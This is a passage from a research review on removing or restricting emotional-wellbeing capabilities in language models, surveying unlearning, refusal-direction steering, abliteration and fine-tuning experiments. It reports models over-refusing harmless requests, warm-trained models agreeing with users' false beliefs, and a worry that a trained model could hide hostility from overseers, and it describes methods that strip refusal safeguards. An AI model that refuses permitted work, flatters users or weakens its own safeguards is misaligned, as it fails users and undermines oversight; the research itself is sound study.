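The simplest way to protect neighbouring facts is to add them to the retain set. Dahal and colleagues looked up ten facts closely related to each target and trained the model to keep them. On a Mistral model, this method scored 0.839 for preserving other facts about the same subject, compared with 0.717 for NPO. On a Llama model, NPO preserved those facts better (0.938 against 0.698) but forgot the targets less completely. Related facts are fairly easy to find for a target such as "Einstein won the Nobel Prize", but much harder to find for a loosely bounded one such as an understanding of grief.

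Ronchetti (2026), in *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models*, protects directions in activation space instead of individual facts. A layer multiplies each incoming activation h by a matrix W. If unlearning adds ΔW to that matrix, the layer's output changes by ΔW·h. The method aims to make this change zero for harmless text:

1. Run a sample of harmless queries and record the activation h at every token.
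2. Average the matrices h·hᵀ and find their main directions, which are at right angles to one another. Keep just enough of these to account for a chosen share τ of the activations' squared length, usually 95%. Make them the columns of a matrix V, each with length one.
3. Form P = I − V·Vᵀ, which deletes those directions from any activation.
4. Use ΔW·P in place of ΔW.

An activation that lies entirely within the protected directions can be written as h = V·c, where c is a list of numbers. Since VᵀV = I,

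P·h = V·c − V·(VᵀV)·c = V·c − V·c = 0

The layer's output therefore changes by ΔW·P·h = 0, however large ΔW is.

Most real activations also have a part outside the protected directions, which the update still acts on. When τ is 95%, this part makes up at most 5% of the squared length, on average over the sample. That can be about 22% of the length (the square root of 0.05), so the guarantee allows some change even to the sample queries.

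Protecting many directions might leave too few for unlearning to use. Ronchetti measured this in four open models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. At the attention output matrices in the last quarter of the layers, 95% of the harmless variance fitted into 8% of the dimensions on average, leaving 92% for unlearning. But this figure comes from 100 sample queries, and the unlearning runs used 2,076, so they probably protected more directions.

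For those runs, Ronchetti used the harmless queries from ConceptGuard as the sample and hacking texts as the forget set. The more successful version applies gradient ascent to small matrices added to the model. With τ at 95%, it reduced a Qwen model's compliance with harmful queries from 22.5% to 3.9% and a Gemma model's from 30.6% to 23.3%. Both models still complied with every harmless query.

The method mostly suppressed the knowledge rather than removing it. The Qwen model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about hacking fell only from 49.3% to 48.0%. A third model, SmolLM3, almost never refused harmful queries before or after unlearning. Ronchetti concludes that the method mainly steers models towards refusals they already tend to make.

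Only one model, Granite, lost much of its hacking knowledge. Its accuracy on hacking questions fell from 38.4% to 28.1%, but its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, also fell, from 52.4% to 32.3%. Since guessing would score 25% on either test, Granite lost 77% of its above-chance accuracy on hacking and 73% on general knowledge. It still complied with 99.8% of the harmless queries, because that test measures only whether a model refuses, not how good its answers are.

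### Why the guarantee weakens for a diffuse domain

Granite's loss is consistent with the mathematical guarantee. The sample queries were about dual-use concepts, and the guarantee does not cover directions that MMLU's other subjects use but the sample does not. Raising τ to 99% protected more directions and increased the MMLU score to 43.3%, but it also left more hacking knowledge in place, with accuracy at 33.3%.

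A wider sample would also protect more, but with a similar drawback. Ronchetti measured how the protected space grows in the models' main internal channel. With τ at 95%, 10 queries took up 4.0% of the dimensions, 100 took up 16.0%, and 500 took up 26.6%. With τ at 99%, 500 queries took up 59.0%. The growth slows as queries accumulate, which suggests that harmless queries share many directions. But if the share kept rising by about 15 percentage points for every tenfold increase in queries, 50,000 queries would take up about 57% even at the lower threshold. Everyday requests involving feelings are probably more varied than questions about 68 technical and social concepts, so they might fill the space faster.

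Which dimensions are free also matters more than what share of them are. If a fraction ρ of the squared length of the forget set's activations lies within the protected directions, unlearning can act only on the remaining 1 − ρ. For virology, a developer could protect cookery, contract law and nearly everything else without raising ρ much, and would face a difficult choice only over a few neighbouring fields, such as immunology and vaccine research. For emotional wellbeing, protecting ordinary requests would raise ρ considerably, because answering so many of them requires the same understanding of people.

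*Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* describes a related technique with the same difficulty. The technique removes directions that are common across many texts before calculating the unlearning update, so that the update affects only what is specific to the target facts. When used to unlearn hazardous biology and hacking facts, it disrupted general performance 30 times less than a leading alternative. This works if the target has its own directions, but much of emotional wellbeing may lie in the common directions, which the technique is designed to leave alone.

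Covering 95% of the variance also doesn't guarantee covering 95% of what matters. In one layer of the Gemma model, which has 2,560 dimensions, 5 directions accounted for 90% of the variance in 500 harmless queries, 61 accounted for 95%, and 688 accounted for 99%. The first few directions are probably common to almost all text. The difference between a tactful email and a tactless one could easily lie among the hundreds of weaker directions that a 95% threshold leaves unprotected.

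A developer could add requests like the bereavement email to the sample and raise the threshold until it covered those weaker directions. That would preserve the model's ability to write the email, but also much of its understanding of grief, which the developer had set out to remove.

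## Refusal experiments: changing what a model declines to do

A developer could make a model decline requests about emotional wellbeing instead of removing its understanding of grief. The model might still write the bereavement email, depending on how precisely the developer could control refusals. Researchers have tested this control by both increasing and reducing models' refusals.

### The refusal direction

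In 2024, Arditi and colleagues discovered that a single direction in a chat model's activation space largely controls whether it refuses harmful requests. To find this refusal direction, researchers record activations for requests that the model refuses and for requests that it answers, average each group, and subtract:

r = mean(refused) − mean(answered)

They then scale r to a length of one. Whatever the two groups have in common cancels out, leaving the decision to refuse but also any other difference between the groups, such as subject or tone.

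Steering adds a multiple of this direction, r, to an activation (h + αr). This makes refusal more likely, and a larger α has a stronger effect. Deleting the part of each activation that lies along r makes refusal less likely. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, repeated the deletion experiment on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Its refusal rate on harmful requests fell from 68% to 20%, and it still answered every ordinary request in the test.

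### Strengthening refusal

Models refuse requests for many reasons besides danger. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) reports a separate refusal direction for each of 11 categories in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The categories included harmful requests, such as help with crime, as well as requests for professional advice the model is not qualified to give, requests too vague to answer, and requests that treat the model as a person.

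The directions were clearly different. In a Gemma model, the cosine between two of them was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and a few pairs were almost at right angles. But steering along any of them had nearly the same effect. The researchers used 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, chosen so that the unsteered model refused half of each. Steering made Gemma refuse 92% to 100% of the harmful prompts and 93% to 100% of the harmless ones, depending on the direction. The direction for unqualified advice, perhaps the category closest to emotional wellbeing, made it refuse all 200.

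These results come from strong steering, which would hide differences between directions, but the two refusal rates also rose together at lower strengths. The harmless prompts were unusually difficult, since the model refused half of them before steering. With weak steering, it would probably refuse everyday requests less often than these prompts.

The cosines may explain why the directions behave alike. Moving an activation along one direction also moves it along another, by the original distance times the cosine between them. With a cosine of 0.5, pushing an activation towards refusing advice also pushes it half as strongly towards refusing help with crime. Joad and colleagues also broke the activations down into simpler features and found a core set shared by many kinds of refusal, along with features specific to one or a few kinds.

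The choice of direction mainly affected the wording. Steering along the direction for requests that treat the model as a person made it stress that it is not human, while the direction for incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) reports a similar split in the same Gemma model. Strengthening one set of features made it refuse 8 of 50 harmless questions on safety grounds and describe learning Spanish as "a complex and potentially dangerous endeavor". Strengthening another set made it deflect 7 of 50 by pointing out that it is a language model. A direction for emotional wellbeing might therefore determine whether the bereaved user gets a helpline number or a reminder that she is talking to software, but she might not get her email either way.

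Over-refusal can also increase when the training data contains no harmful requests. In *Constitutional Adapters*, Lowet and Kurzeja (2026) generated about 18,000 stories and advice conversations in which an AI acts on the principles in Anthropic's constitution for Claude. They trained small add-ons for a model on these documents and similar add-ons on documents about careful work, then subtracted the second from the first to try to isolate the effect of the principles.

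On a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, these add-ons raised the refusal score on harmless requests by 10 to 18 percentage points, about as much as steering along the ordinary refusal direction. The score counts a partial refusal as half, and the requests came from tests designed to provoke wrongful refusals, so the increase on everyday requests would probably be smaller. One version of the add-on used directions perpendicular to the ordinary refusal direction, so avoiding that direction does not prevent over-refusal.

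The add-ons barely changed scores on general knowledge and school mathematics but lowered scores on coding and tool use. Reducing the add-ons' strength made the model more likely to answer harmless requests but also weakened its defences against misuse.

The order of training may also matter. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) describes teaching models to refuse unsafe requests and to decline questions they could not answer. Teaching them to refuse unsafe requests first substantially reduced their general ability, while the reverse order preserved it.

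### Declining a diffuse subject

None of these experiments tried to make a model decline to discuss emotional wellbeing. Politics may be the nearest subject tested, because it also comes up in many ordinary conversations. In *Refusal Steering*, García-Ferrero, Montero and Orus (2025) steered a Qwen model with 80 billion parameters to decline questions about world politics. Weak steering raised the refusal rate on these questions from 25% to nearly 50%, with little effect on 100 general prompts. Stronger steering raised it to 72%, with a modest rise in refusals of general prompts. When the researchers aimed for 100%, the model refused most general prompts too.

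Getting the model to refuse the last political questions may have caused the most capability loss because those questions resemble ordinary ones. One test question asked whether the NHS, Britain's health service, is collapsing, which is about healthcare as much as politics. The same might happen with a bounded subject, but the researchers did not test one.

Fine-tuning can have a similar side effect. In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model to refuse requests for political manipulation but still answer factual questions about politics. Training on refusals alone raised the model's refusal rate from 9.5% to 84.8% on the targeted requests, but also from 2% to 74% on XSTest, a set of 250 safe prompts that resemble harmful ones.

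Better training data prevented much of this. In runs that also included about 5,000 harmless requests, the model refused between 4% and 25% of the XSTest prompts. It refused fewest when trained on its own answers to the harmless requests rather than another model's. The researchers also rewrote manipulative requests as similar but harmless ones and added about 5,000 of these to the training data. The model then wrongly refused 4.2% of new requests of this kind, down from 32.9%, and still refused 87.7% of their harmful counterparts, down from 91.9%.

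This is encouraging for a developer who can say how the two halves of each pair differ. Manipulation and information are different aims, though they are often hard to tell apart. But for emotional wellbeing, someone would have to decide which of two similar messages about a father's death the model should answer, and careful people would disagree.

*C-ΔΘ* (2026) allows a rough comparison between subjects. It describes a method that makes a model refuse one category of request by changing only the parts of the network that drive refusal. Before the change, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model refused 1.4% of harmless requests. The table shows its refusal rates afterwards.

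| Category | Harmful requests refused (%) | Harmless requests refused (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Crime | 84.6 | 6.6 |
| Hate | 75.4 | 3.4 |
| Sexual content | 52.8 | 11.4 |
| Health | 39.8 | 8.0 |
| Legal | 27.8 | 8.8 |

In both columns, the method did worse on health and legal questions, which are common in everyday use, than on crime or hate. That fits the expectation that diffuse subjects are harder to decline selectively. However, crime is also a broad subject, and before the change the model may have refused more of the harmful requests about crime than about law.

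### Why wrongful refusals depend on the task

Maskey and colleagues studied safe tasks that contain alarming text, such as a request to translate a violent sentence. In their Llama model, activations clustered mainly by task. Wrongly refused requests stayed within their task's cluster, a short distance from the requests the model answered. The direction of that shift varied between tasks, whereas the direction for harmful requests was much the same across tasks. Wrongful refusals also took more dimensions to describe than refusals of harmful requests.

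The two kinds of refusal, wrongful and justified, overlap only partly, so one direction cannot control both precisely. Deleting the shared refusal direction reduced wrongful refusals from 55% to 25%, but it also reduced justified refusals from 65% to 20%. Steering adapted to each task eliminated wrongful refusals but reduced justified ones from 65% to 30%.

In a larger set of 12 tasks, the model wrongly refused 36.7% of translations but only 0.5% of requests to shuffle the words in a sentence. It wrongly refused 6.5% of requests to draft emails and notes. That last figure may understate the problem, because the researchers counted many other refusals to draft messages as justified, reasoning that the message might repeat harmful content.

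If other models work in the same way, a developer who steers a model away from emotional wellbeing will have to correct wrongful refusals separately in many tasks. The model might refuse to write a bereavement email, translate a condolence card or edit a short story about a divorce, and fixing one of these refusals might not fix the others. A developer who steers a model away from virology would have the same problem in fewer tasks, because few everyday tasks involve virology.

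The evidence for this is still limited. The main analysis included only 48 wrongful refusals, all from translation and sentiment labelling. The tasks also used fixed instructions, which made them easier to tell apart than real requests.

### What else changes when refusal is weakened

If refusal is separate from a model's other abilities, weakening it should leave them unchanged. Arditi and colleagues weakened refusal in ordinary chat models and found that the models' general abilities barely declined.

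This seems less true of reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2026), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, weakened refusal in four such models, then tested them on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and difficult reasoning problems. Scores fell in 10 of the 12 comparisons, typically by 5% to 30% of their original value. Any single drop may be noise, since the mathematics competition has only 30 problems, but noise is less likely to explain so many drops. Reasoning models may be more vulnerable because a small disturbance can affect every step of a long argument. In some cases, the models' reasoning got stuck in a loop or turned into gibberish.

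Weakening refusal can also change a model's judgement on questions that give it no reason to refuse. In *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, Fafuła (2026) compared two models from the Gemma and Qwen families with versions that someone else had altered by abliteration, the popular name for deleting the refusal direction from a model's parameters. Each model read the same analysis of 60 Polish companies over 18 weeks and predicted whether each share price would rise or fall, five times per company per week, for a total of 21,600 decisions across all the models. The original models never refused.

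The altered Gemma predicted a rise 12.2 percentage points more often than the original Gemma, and the altered Qwen did so 7.4 points more often than the original Qwen. Both altered models were more optimistic than their originals whether the market rose or fell. They also used fewer words expressing uncertainty when asked to criticise their own decisions. None of the models had any skill at predicting prices, so the changes reflect how the models tend to answer rather than how well they can predict.

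Expressed confidence, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose by 0.109 in Qwen and fell by 0.008 in Gemma. The average fall in Gemma is tiny, but the share of its decisions with a confidence of 0.6 or less rose from 16% to 30%. The refusal direction seems likely to overlap with different features in each model, because both models should have become more confident if refusal had simply been holding them back.

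The cause is uncertain because both altered models came from one publisher, whose exact procedure is not public and may have changed more than the refusal direction. Fafuła also used only one task, in Polish, with the model playing a research director, so the optimism may not appear elsewhere.

Training a model for another purpose can weaken its refusals. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on Alpaca, a set of harmless instructions, weakened refusal in all 21 trials on seven chat models. Compliance with harmful requests rose by a median of 22 percentage points, although simple classifiers could still identify harmful requests from the models' activations. A model taught to decline emotional subjects might likewise stop declining them after routine fine-tuning, even if it could still recognise them.

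### Unlearning refusal in one area

Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026), in *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment in LLMs*, make perhaps the best comparison between a narrower and a broader target. They used NPO, the unlearning method described earlier, to make models unlearn refusal in one area, either cybersecurity or public safety. The table gives the percentage of requests the models then refused in each of seven areas.

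| Area | Mistral: original | Mistral: cybersecurity unlearned | Mistral: safety unlearned | Qwen: original | Qwen: cybersecurity unlearned | Qwen: safety unlearned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 67.0 | 6.0 | 10.0 | 93.0 | 10.0 | 13.0 |
| Safety | 94.0 | 64.0 | 36.6 | 98.0 | 91.0 | 18.3 |
| Toxicity | 100.0 | 99.0 | 96.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 71.0 |
| Bias | 96.5 | 94.5 | 39.5 | 100.0 | 94.5 | 62.0 |
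| Medical and legal | 45.8 | 39.6 | 16.7 | 41.7 | 41.7 | 33.3 |
| Privacy | 28.0 | 28.0 | 9.5 | 32.0 | 32.0 | 25.0 |
| Sensitive content | 22.8 | 23.7 | 16.7 | 35.0 | 24.6 | 7.0 |

Unlearning cybersecurity refusals lowered the average refusal rate across the five untargeted areas by 1.7 percentage points in Mistral and 3.2 in Qwen. Unlearning safety refusals lowered it by 22.9 points in Mistral and 22.1 in Qwen. Scores on MMLU, the general knowledge test, barely changed, partly because the researchers stopped training before the scores could fall far.

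For Mistral, the two runs used the same method and roughly 600 examples each, so the difference probably comes from the target. The Qwen comparison is harder to interpret because the safety run changed the whole model, while the cybersecurity run trained only a small add-on. Safety is also a loose category. The researchers used a language model to sort requests into it, and some may have belonged partly to other areas. The experiment is therefore a fair imitation of removing a diffuse domain, though it concerns a model's willingness to refuse rather than its ability.

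The name "emergent misalignment" comes from earlier work, in which training a model to write insecure code made it give malicious answers on unrelated subjects. Mushtaq and colleagues measured only refusal rates, so they found a milder effect than the name suggests. López-Ávila and colleagues saw a similar spread in the opposite direction. Teaching their model to refuse political manipulation cut its unsafe responses on three general tests from 26.3% to 0.1%.

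Similarity between the model's representations may explain the pattern. Mushtaq and colleagues calculated a direction for each target at an early layer of Mistral and compared it with activations for requests in the other areas. The cybersecurity direction was most similar to safety requests, which also lost the most refusals. The safety direction overlapped broadly with every other area. These results support the theory that shared structure causes spillover, but two targets are too few to show how reliably similarity predicts damage.

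The researchers repaired part of the damage by training on refusals from the affected areas at the same time. In Mistral, this restored cybersecurity refusals to 69.5%, slightly above the original rate, but refusals of biased requests recovered only to 56.5%. Like a retain set, this method requires the developer to know which areas need protection.

### Whether finer control would solve the problem

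Many of these side effects come from crude interventions, so better ones might avoid them. In Maskey and colleagues' test, task-adapted steering clearly outperformed steering with the shared direction. Joad and colleagues found that after they removed the direction for safety refusals, the model still refused about 30% to 50% of requests that were vague, impossible or addressed to it as a person. Researchers can therefore weaken one kind of refusal without fully removing the others, even though strengthening any one kind affected them all.

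Larger models may keep different kinds of refusal further apart. García-Ferrero and colleagues reduced the 80-billion-parameter model's refusals on sensitive Chinese politics from 92% to 24%, using a direction calculated from a wide range of requests. The model still refused 99% of harmful requests. In two 4-billion-parameter models, refusals of harmful requests fell from 98% to 78% and from 99% to 55%. Most of the experiments above used models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, so they may exaggerate the problem for today's leading models. But the largest model's score on engineering questions still fell from 76.9% to 67.7%.

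Making an intervention more selective can also undo much of its intended effect. *OPIUM* (2026) reports that ordinary steering cut a Qwen model's compliance with harmful requests from 32.5% to 14.1%, but also cut its full compliance with harmless ones from 56.3% to 38.4%. A more selective method raised full compliance with harmless requests to 61.3%, above its original level, but compliance with harmful requests was 27.5%, so only about a quarter of the original reduction remained.

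The case for adapting to each task is also weaker outside Llama. Maskey and colleagues found that in Llama, a single direction captured 80% of the variation between tasks for justified refusals and 47% for wrongful ones. The figures were 79% and 75% in a Qwen model, and 74% and 67% in a Gemma model. In those two models, wrongful refusals were almost as similar across tasks as justified ones, so correcting each task separately might help less.

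Where tasks do differ, a developer could restrict the model by task instead of by subject. The model might decline to act as a counsellor but still draft emails, translate letters and edit stories, even emotional ones. It would be more likely to write the bereavement email than a model barred from the subject of emotional wellbeing, because the user is asking for a familiar task. The restriction would be harder to apply if she asked for the email and then wrote that she couldn't face going back to work at all. She might want a longer absence added to the draft, or she might want to talk about her father.

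## Fine-tuning experiments: warmth, distress and care

A developer who is worried about emotional conversations could fine-tune a model to behave differently in them rather than decline them. Fine-tuning could make the model's tone cooler, stop the model from expressing distress about itself, or teach it a set way of responding to a distressed user. These changes affect warmth, expressed emotion and competence respectively, the three senses of "emotional" distinguished earlier. Researchers have run experiments on each change, and these come closer to emotional wellbeing than the removal experiments do, although none aimed to remove the domain.

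### Training models to be warmer

In the largest experiment on tone, reported in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) trained models to be warmer. They had GPT-4o rewrite the 3,667 replies in 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations to sound warmer while keeping their meaning, for example by adding empathy, informal phrasing and words such as "we". They then fine-tuned five models on the rewritten replies: Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, Mistral-Small, a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, and GPT-4o.

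The researchers tested the models on questions with checkable answers. Training the models to be warmer raised error rates by an average of 8.6 percentage points on medical exam questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on general knowledge. The original models got 4% to 35% of questions wrong, depending on the test. The paper's abstract gives an increase of 10 to 30 points, which is higher than any of these averages and presumably refers to particular models and conditions.

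The researchers also added a sentence or two to each question. In one example, a user says they feel down about everything and think the Earth is flat. The original model corrects the mistake, while the warm model offers sympathy and agrees. The table shows how many percentage points higher the warm models' error rates were than the originals'. The figures come from separate statistical models, so small differences between them mean little.

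| What the user adds to the question | Extra errors by warm models |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| Admiration or deference towards the model | 5.2 |
| An emotion (average of three) | 8.9 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A false belief | 11.0 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

Warm training did the most harm to people like the bereaved user. If she wrongly believed that her contract gave her two weeks of paid leave, a warm model might be more likely to put that in the email.

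Standard tests mostly would not have revealed the problem. The warm models did about as well as the originals on MMLU and school mathematics, except that the smallest one lost 8.6 points on MMLU, and they refused harmful requests about as often. Their replies were shorter, averaging 734 characters compared with 877, but controlling for length only reduced the average increase in errors from 7.4 points to 7.0. Instructing a model to be warm, instead of fine-tuning it, had similar but smaller and less consistent effects.

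### Training models to be colder

Ibrahim and colleagues also gave three of the models the opposite training, which is closer to what a developer removing emotion would do. They rewrote the same replies to be direct, concise and emotionally neutral, and fine-tuned the Qwen model, the larger Llama model and GPT-4o on them. Across the test conditions, the error rates of these cold models ranged from 3 percentage points above those of the original models to 13 points below. Qwen and GPT-4o stayed close to their originals, and Llama improved slightly. The cold models consistently made fewer errors than the warm ones, and 79% of these differences were statistically significant.

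Removing warmth therefore reduced these models' factual accuracy little or not at all. The researchers ran this comparison to check that fine-tuning itself was not causing the errors, and it works well as that check. It is weaker evidence about what a model loses when it becomes less emotional, because all the questions had factual answers. A model can name the right drug for an infection without detecting that the user is frightened. Nobody tested whether the cold models could still write a tactful email or recognize when a user wanted comfort instead of advice.

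The cold replies also presumably kept the content of the originals. If ChatGPT had recognized that a user was grieving and suggested something sensible, the cold version would have made the same suggestion in fewer words. The training data therefore still contained examples of how to respond to feelings. Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that the rewriting may have changed more than warmth, and a direct, concise style could itself improve accuracy. GPT-4o also needed a lower learning rate for cold training than for warm training, because the cold version was more prone to sudden drops and instability.

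The harm from warm training may come largely from the examples. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that people often have to choose between being kind and being honest in conversation, so a model that learns to sound kind also learns to avoid contradicting people. Cheung and Yang had found that warm training can also make models more willing to help with harmful requests. To prevent this, in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026), they changed the training examples by rewriting users' messages to be blunt and sceptical and pairing them with warm but calming replies. Training on these pairs made all four models they tested safer than they had been originally, and the models still sounded warmer.

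Rewriting only the users' messages recovered much of the safety but lost the gain in warmth. Cheung and Yang also compared the direction for warmth in the models' activations with the direction for complying with harmful requests. The new data seemed to reduce their overlap. This fits the geometric account of spillover, though they call the evidence suggestive. Even with the new data, MMLU scores fell modestly in all four models.

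### Training a model out of distress

Gemma, Google's family of open models, sometimes expresses despair when a user keeps rejecting its answers. One reply included the sentence "I am clearly failing spectacularly at this problem." In *Gemma Needs Help*, Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) set out to measure and reduce this behaviour.

Researchers gave nine models a range of tasks, including number puzzles with no solution, and rejected every answer. Another model rated the frustration in each reply from 0 to 10, with 5 or above counted as high. The 27-billion-parameter Gemma model reached high frustration in more than 70% of eight-turn conversations. For models outside the Gemma and Gemini families, the figure was below 1%.

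The difference seems to come from Google's later training, not from pretraining. Soligo and colleagues gave several models the neutral opening of a reply and had them continue it. The finished Gemma model became highly frustrated in 6% of continuations, compared with 2% for the version with only pretraining. The finished Qwen and OLMo models never did. A habit that fine-tuning has strengthened may be easier to undo than an understanding of grief built up throughout pretraining.

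The researchers first tried to reduce Gemma's frustration by fine-tuning it to imitate 650 calm replies, mixed with 500 ordinary examples. This did not work, even on the puzzles, and one variant slightly increased the frustration.

Direct preference optimisation, a form of preference training, worked far better. It uses pairs of replies to the same request, here one calm and one frustrated, and minimises

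−log σ(β · [log(p/p₀ for the calm reply) − log(p/p₀ for the frustrated reply)])

The symbols p, p₀ and β have the same meanings as in the formula for NPO, the unlearning method described earlier, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The quantity falls as the calm reply becomes more likely relative to the frustrated one. NPO uses only the half of this comparison that covers the frustrated reply, so it makes unwanted text less likely without making any particular replacement more likely.

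Training Gemma once on 280 pairs reduced its average rate of high-frustration replies across the tests from 35% to 0.3%. All the pairs came from number puzzles, but the effect extended to factual questions, ordinary requests and hostile users. In a separate test, a second model tried to provoke negative emotions in open conversation, and Gemma's scores for those emotions fell to about the level of comparable Llama and Qwen models.

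Soligo and colleagues found no loss of ability on tests of mathematics, graduate-level science, reasoning and common misconceptions, or on EmoBench, which tests how well a model understands emotions and applies that understanding. The EmoBench result is the most relevant for a developer, because it suggests that a model can largely stop expressing distress without becoming worse at dealing with other people's distress. However, the training targeted only frustration and similar emotions. It did not teach the model to stop offering sympathy, which may be harder to separate from understanding emotions.

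To test whether the training had changed only Gemma's wording, the researchers repeated it with adapters, which are small trainable additions to the network, in selected layers. Adapters from layer 40 onwards had little effect, while adapters in layers 30 to 35 alone worked nearly as well as adapters in every layer. If only the wording had changed, adapters in the late layers should have been enough. The researchers also estimated the emotions represented in the middle layers and found that negative ones were much weaker after training, even when the model was processing highly frustrated text.

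But the training did not remove the ability to express distress. When the researchers had the model continue a reply that was already spiraling into despair, 38% of its continuations scored at least 5. The original Gemma's continuations scored that high more often, and those of the version from before fine-tuning did so about as often. In this report's terms, the result is between removal and suppression.

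Soligo and colleagues warn against relying on this method in more capable models. Such a model might learn to hide anger or disgust towards a user while still acting on it, and developers would lose a warning sign. They think Gemma probably can't do this, since its breakdowns are often incoherent. They would prefer developers to prevent the problem earlier in training, and they doubt that the goal should be a model that expresses almost no emotion.

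In a smaller experiment, *When AI Says It Feels*, Ishikawa, Ikeda and Ohba (2026) trained two versions of each of five models, which had 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, on questions such as "Do you fear death?" They rewarded one version for answering as if it had feelings and the other for answering as if it had none. They trained each version five times from different random starting points.

On EQ-Bench, a test of emotional intelligence, the expressive versions scored between 1.8 points lower and 1.3 points higher than the unexpressive ones, with no clear pattern. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the expressive versions did consistently worse, by 0.5 to 1.9 points. So there is again little sign that expressing feelings and understanding them depend on each other. But Ishikawa and colleagues compared the two trained versions with each other instead of with the original models,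 because they had found that this kind of extra training generally made models worse, whatever its subject. Both versions could therefore have lost the same amount of emotional skill without the comparison showing it.

### Whether ordinary tasks use emotion features

If a model used its representations of emotion only when discussing emotion, deleting them would do little harm elsewhere. The 171 representations that Anthropic researchers found in Claude Sonnet 4.5 suggest that it uses them much more widely. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, explain how they found them:

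1. For each of 171 emotion words, they had Claude write 12 short stories on each of 100 topics, in which a character feels that emotion.
2. They averaged the model's activations over the stories for each emotion, starting from the 50th token, when the emotion should be clear.
3. They subtracted the average over all the emotions, leaving a direction for each one.
4. They removed from these directions whatever lay along the main directions of emotionally neutral text, using enough of those to explain half the variation in it.

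The last step makes the emotion directions look more separate from ordinary text than they might otherwise, but the researchers report that their main findings hold without it.

These directions respond to practical requests. In one test, a user has taken Tylenol for pain and asks for help getting more. When the researchers raised the dose from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams, the signal for "terrified" rose in the later layers, even though the user says they feel great. The signal therefore reflects the danger rather than the user's stated mood. In another test, the signal for "loving" rose just before the model began its reply in all eight scenarios, including one where a user complains about having to write a boring sales report.

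The signals at that point also predict the emotional tone of what the model writes next, with a correlation of 0.87, compared with 0.59 for signals at the end of the user's message.

Sofroniew and colleagues also tested whether the directions influence the model's choices. They had it choose between pairs of activities and calculated a rating for each activity from the results, as in chess. Strengthening the "blissful" direction while the model read about an activity raised that activity's rating by 212 points on average, and strengthening "hostile" lowered it by 303. Emotion features may even influence programming. Anthropic suggests in its summary of the research that strengthening calm, or weakening the link between failed software tests and desperation, could make a model less likely to write hacky code.

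These results suggest that deleting emotion features would affect tasks that don't seem emotional. They don't show that a model needs the features to program well. Adding a direction to a model's activations shows that the model responds to it, but the model might program just as well without it, or even better in the case of desperation.

The number of directions a developer would have to delete depends partly on how they are arranged. One axis, running roughly from unpleasant to pleasant, explains 26% of the variation among the 171 directions. Another, running from calm to intense, explains 15%. Deleting both axes would leave 59% of the variation. A model presumably also uses the pleasant–unpleasant axis for tasks such as summarising product reviews, so deleting it would make the model worse at those too.

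*World Properties without World Models* (2026) questions whether such directions represent emotions at all, or mostly the words that tend to appear near them. One of Claude's stories about desperation describes a man who is facing arrest, has lost his job and has been left by his wife. It never uses the word "desperate" but contains many words that often appear with it. When the procedure was repeated with new stories, simple word vectors, which represent a word the same way in every context, were enough to identify the emotions, even on new topics. Directions taken from the stories were 0.06 to 0.28 more accurate than vectors for the emotion words alone, but those vectors still accounted for much of the result.

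This criticism weakens the evidence from the stories. It is less convincing for the Tylenol test, where only one digit changes, and it does not address the experiments on the model's choices. If the directions partly represent associations with words such as "job" and "wife", a developer who deletes them to remove emotion could also change how the model handles the many ordinary texts that contain those words.

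### Teaching a fixed response to distress

*PSYCHOSAFE*, by Barmina, Torrielli and colleagues (2026), comes closer to the third sense, competence with a user's feelings. The team wanted models to refuse dangerous requests in a way that supports the person asking. They collected 8,019 requests about suicide and self-harm, sexual crimes, substance use, weapons and violence. They wrote only 14 answers, based on methods such as psychological first aid, and reused each for many requests. Every answer has the same four parts: a gentle refusal, a calming or self-help step, a referral to outside help, and a supportive closing.

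They fine-tuned a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters on 7,019 of these pairs, adding reasoning written by another model. As an alternative, they put the same principles into a long prompt with instructions to adapt the reply to the user's situation and to answer educational questions normally. A larger model then judged the replies to 500 new requests. The table gives the share of replies that were refusals, the share that referred the user to outside help, and average scores from 1 to 5 for the use of psychological methods and for relevance.

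| Model | Refused (%) | Referred (%) | Psychological methods | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, minimal prompt | 90.6 | 64.8 | 3.38 | 3.90 |
| Original, PsychoSafe prompt | 96.0 | 95.2 | 4.56 | 4.52 |
| Fine-tuned, minimal prompt | 100.0 | 99.8 | 3.86 | 3.37 |
| Fine-tuned, PsychoSafe prompt | 99.8 | 99.1 | 3.78 | 3.38 |

Fine-tuning made the model refuse and refer users elsewhere almost every time, but its replies became less relevant. Barmina and colleagues found that many of the low-scoring replies followed a generic crisis template. In some, the model treated factual or harmless requests as emergencies. In others, it mistook victims or witnesses of violence for people planning it and urged them to reflect on their actions. The original model with the long prompt improved on every measure, so the loss came from how the researchers taught the behaviour rather than from the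 behaviour itself. The training data reused each sample answer for about 500 requests, so it did little to teach the model to adapt its replies.

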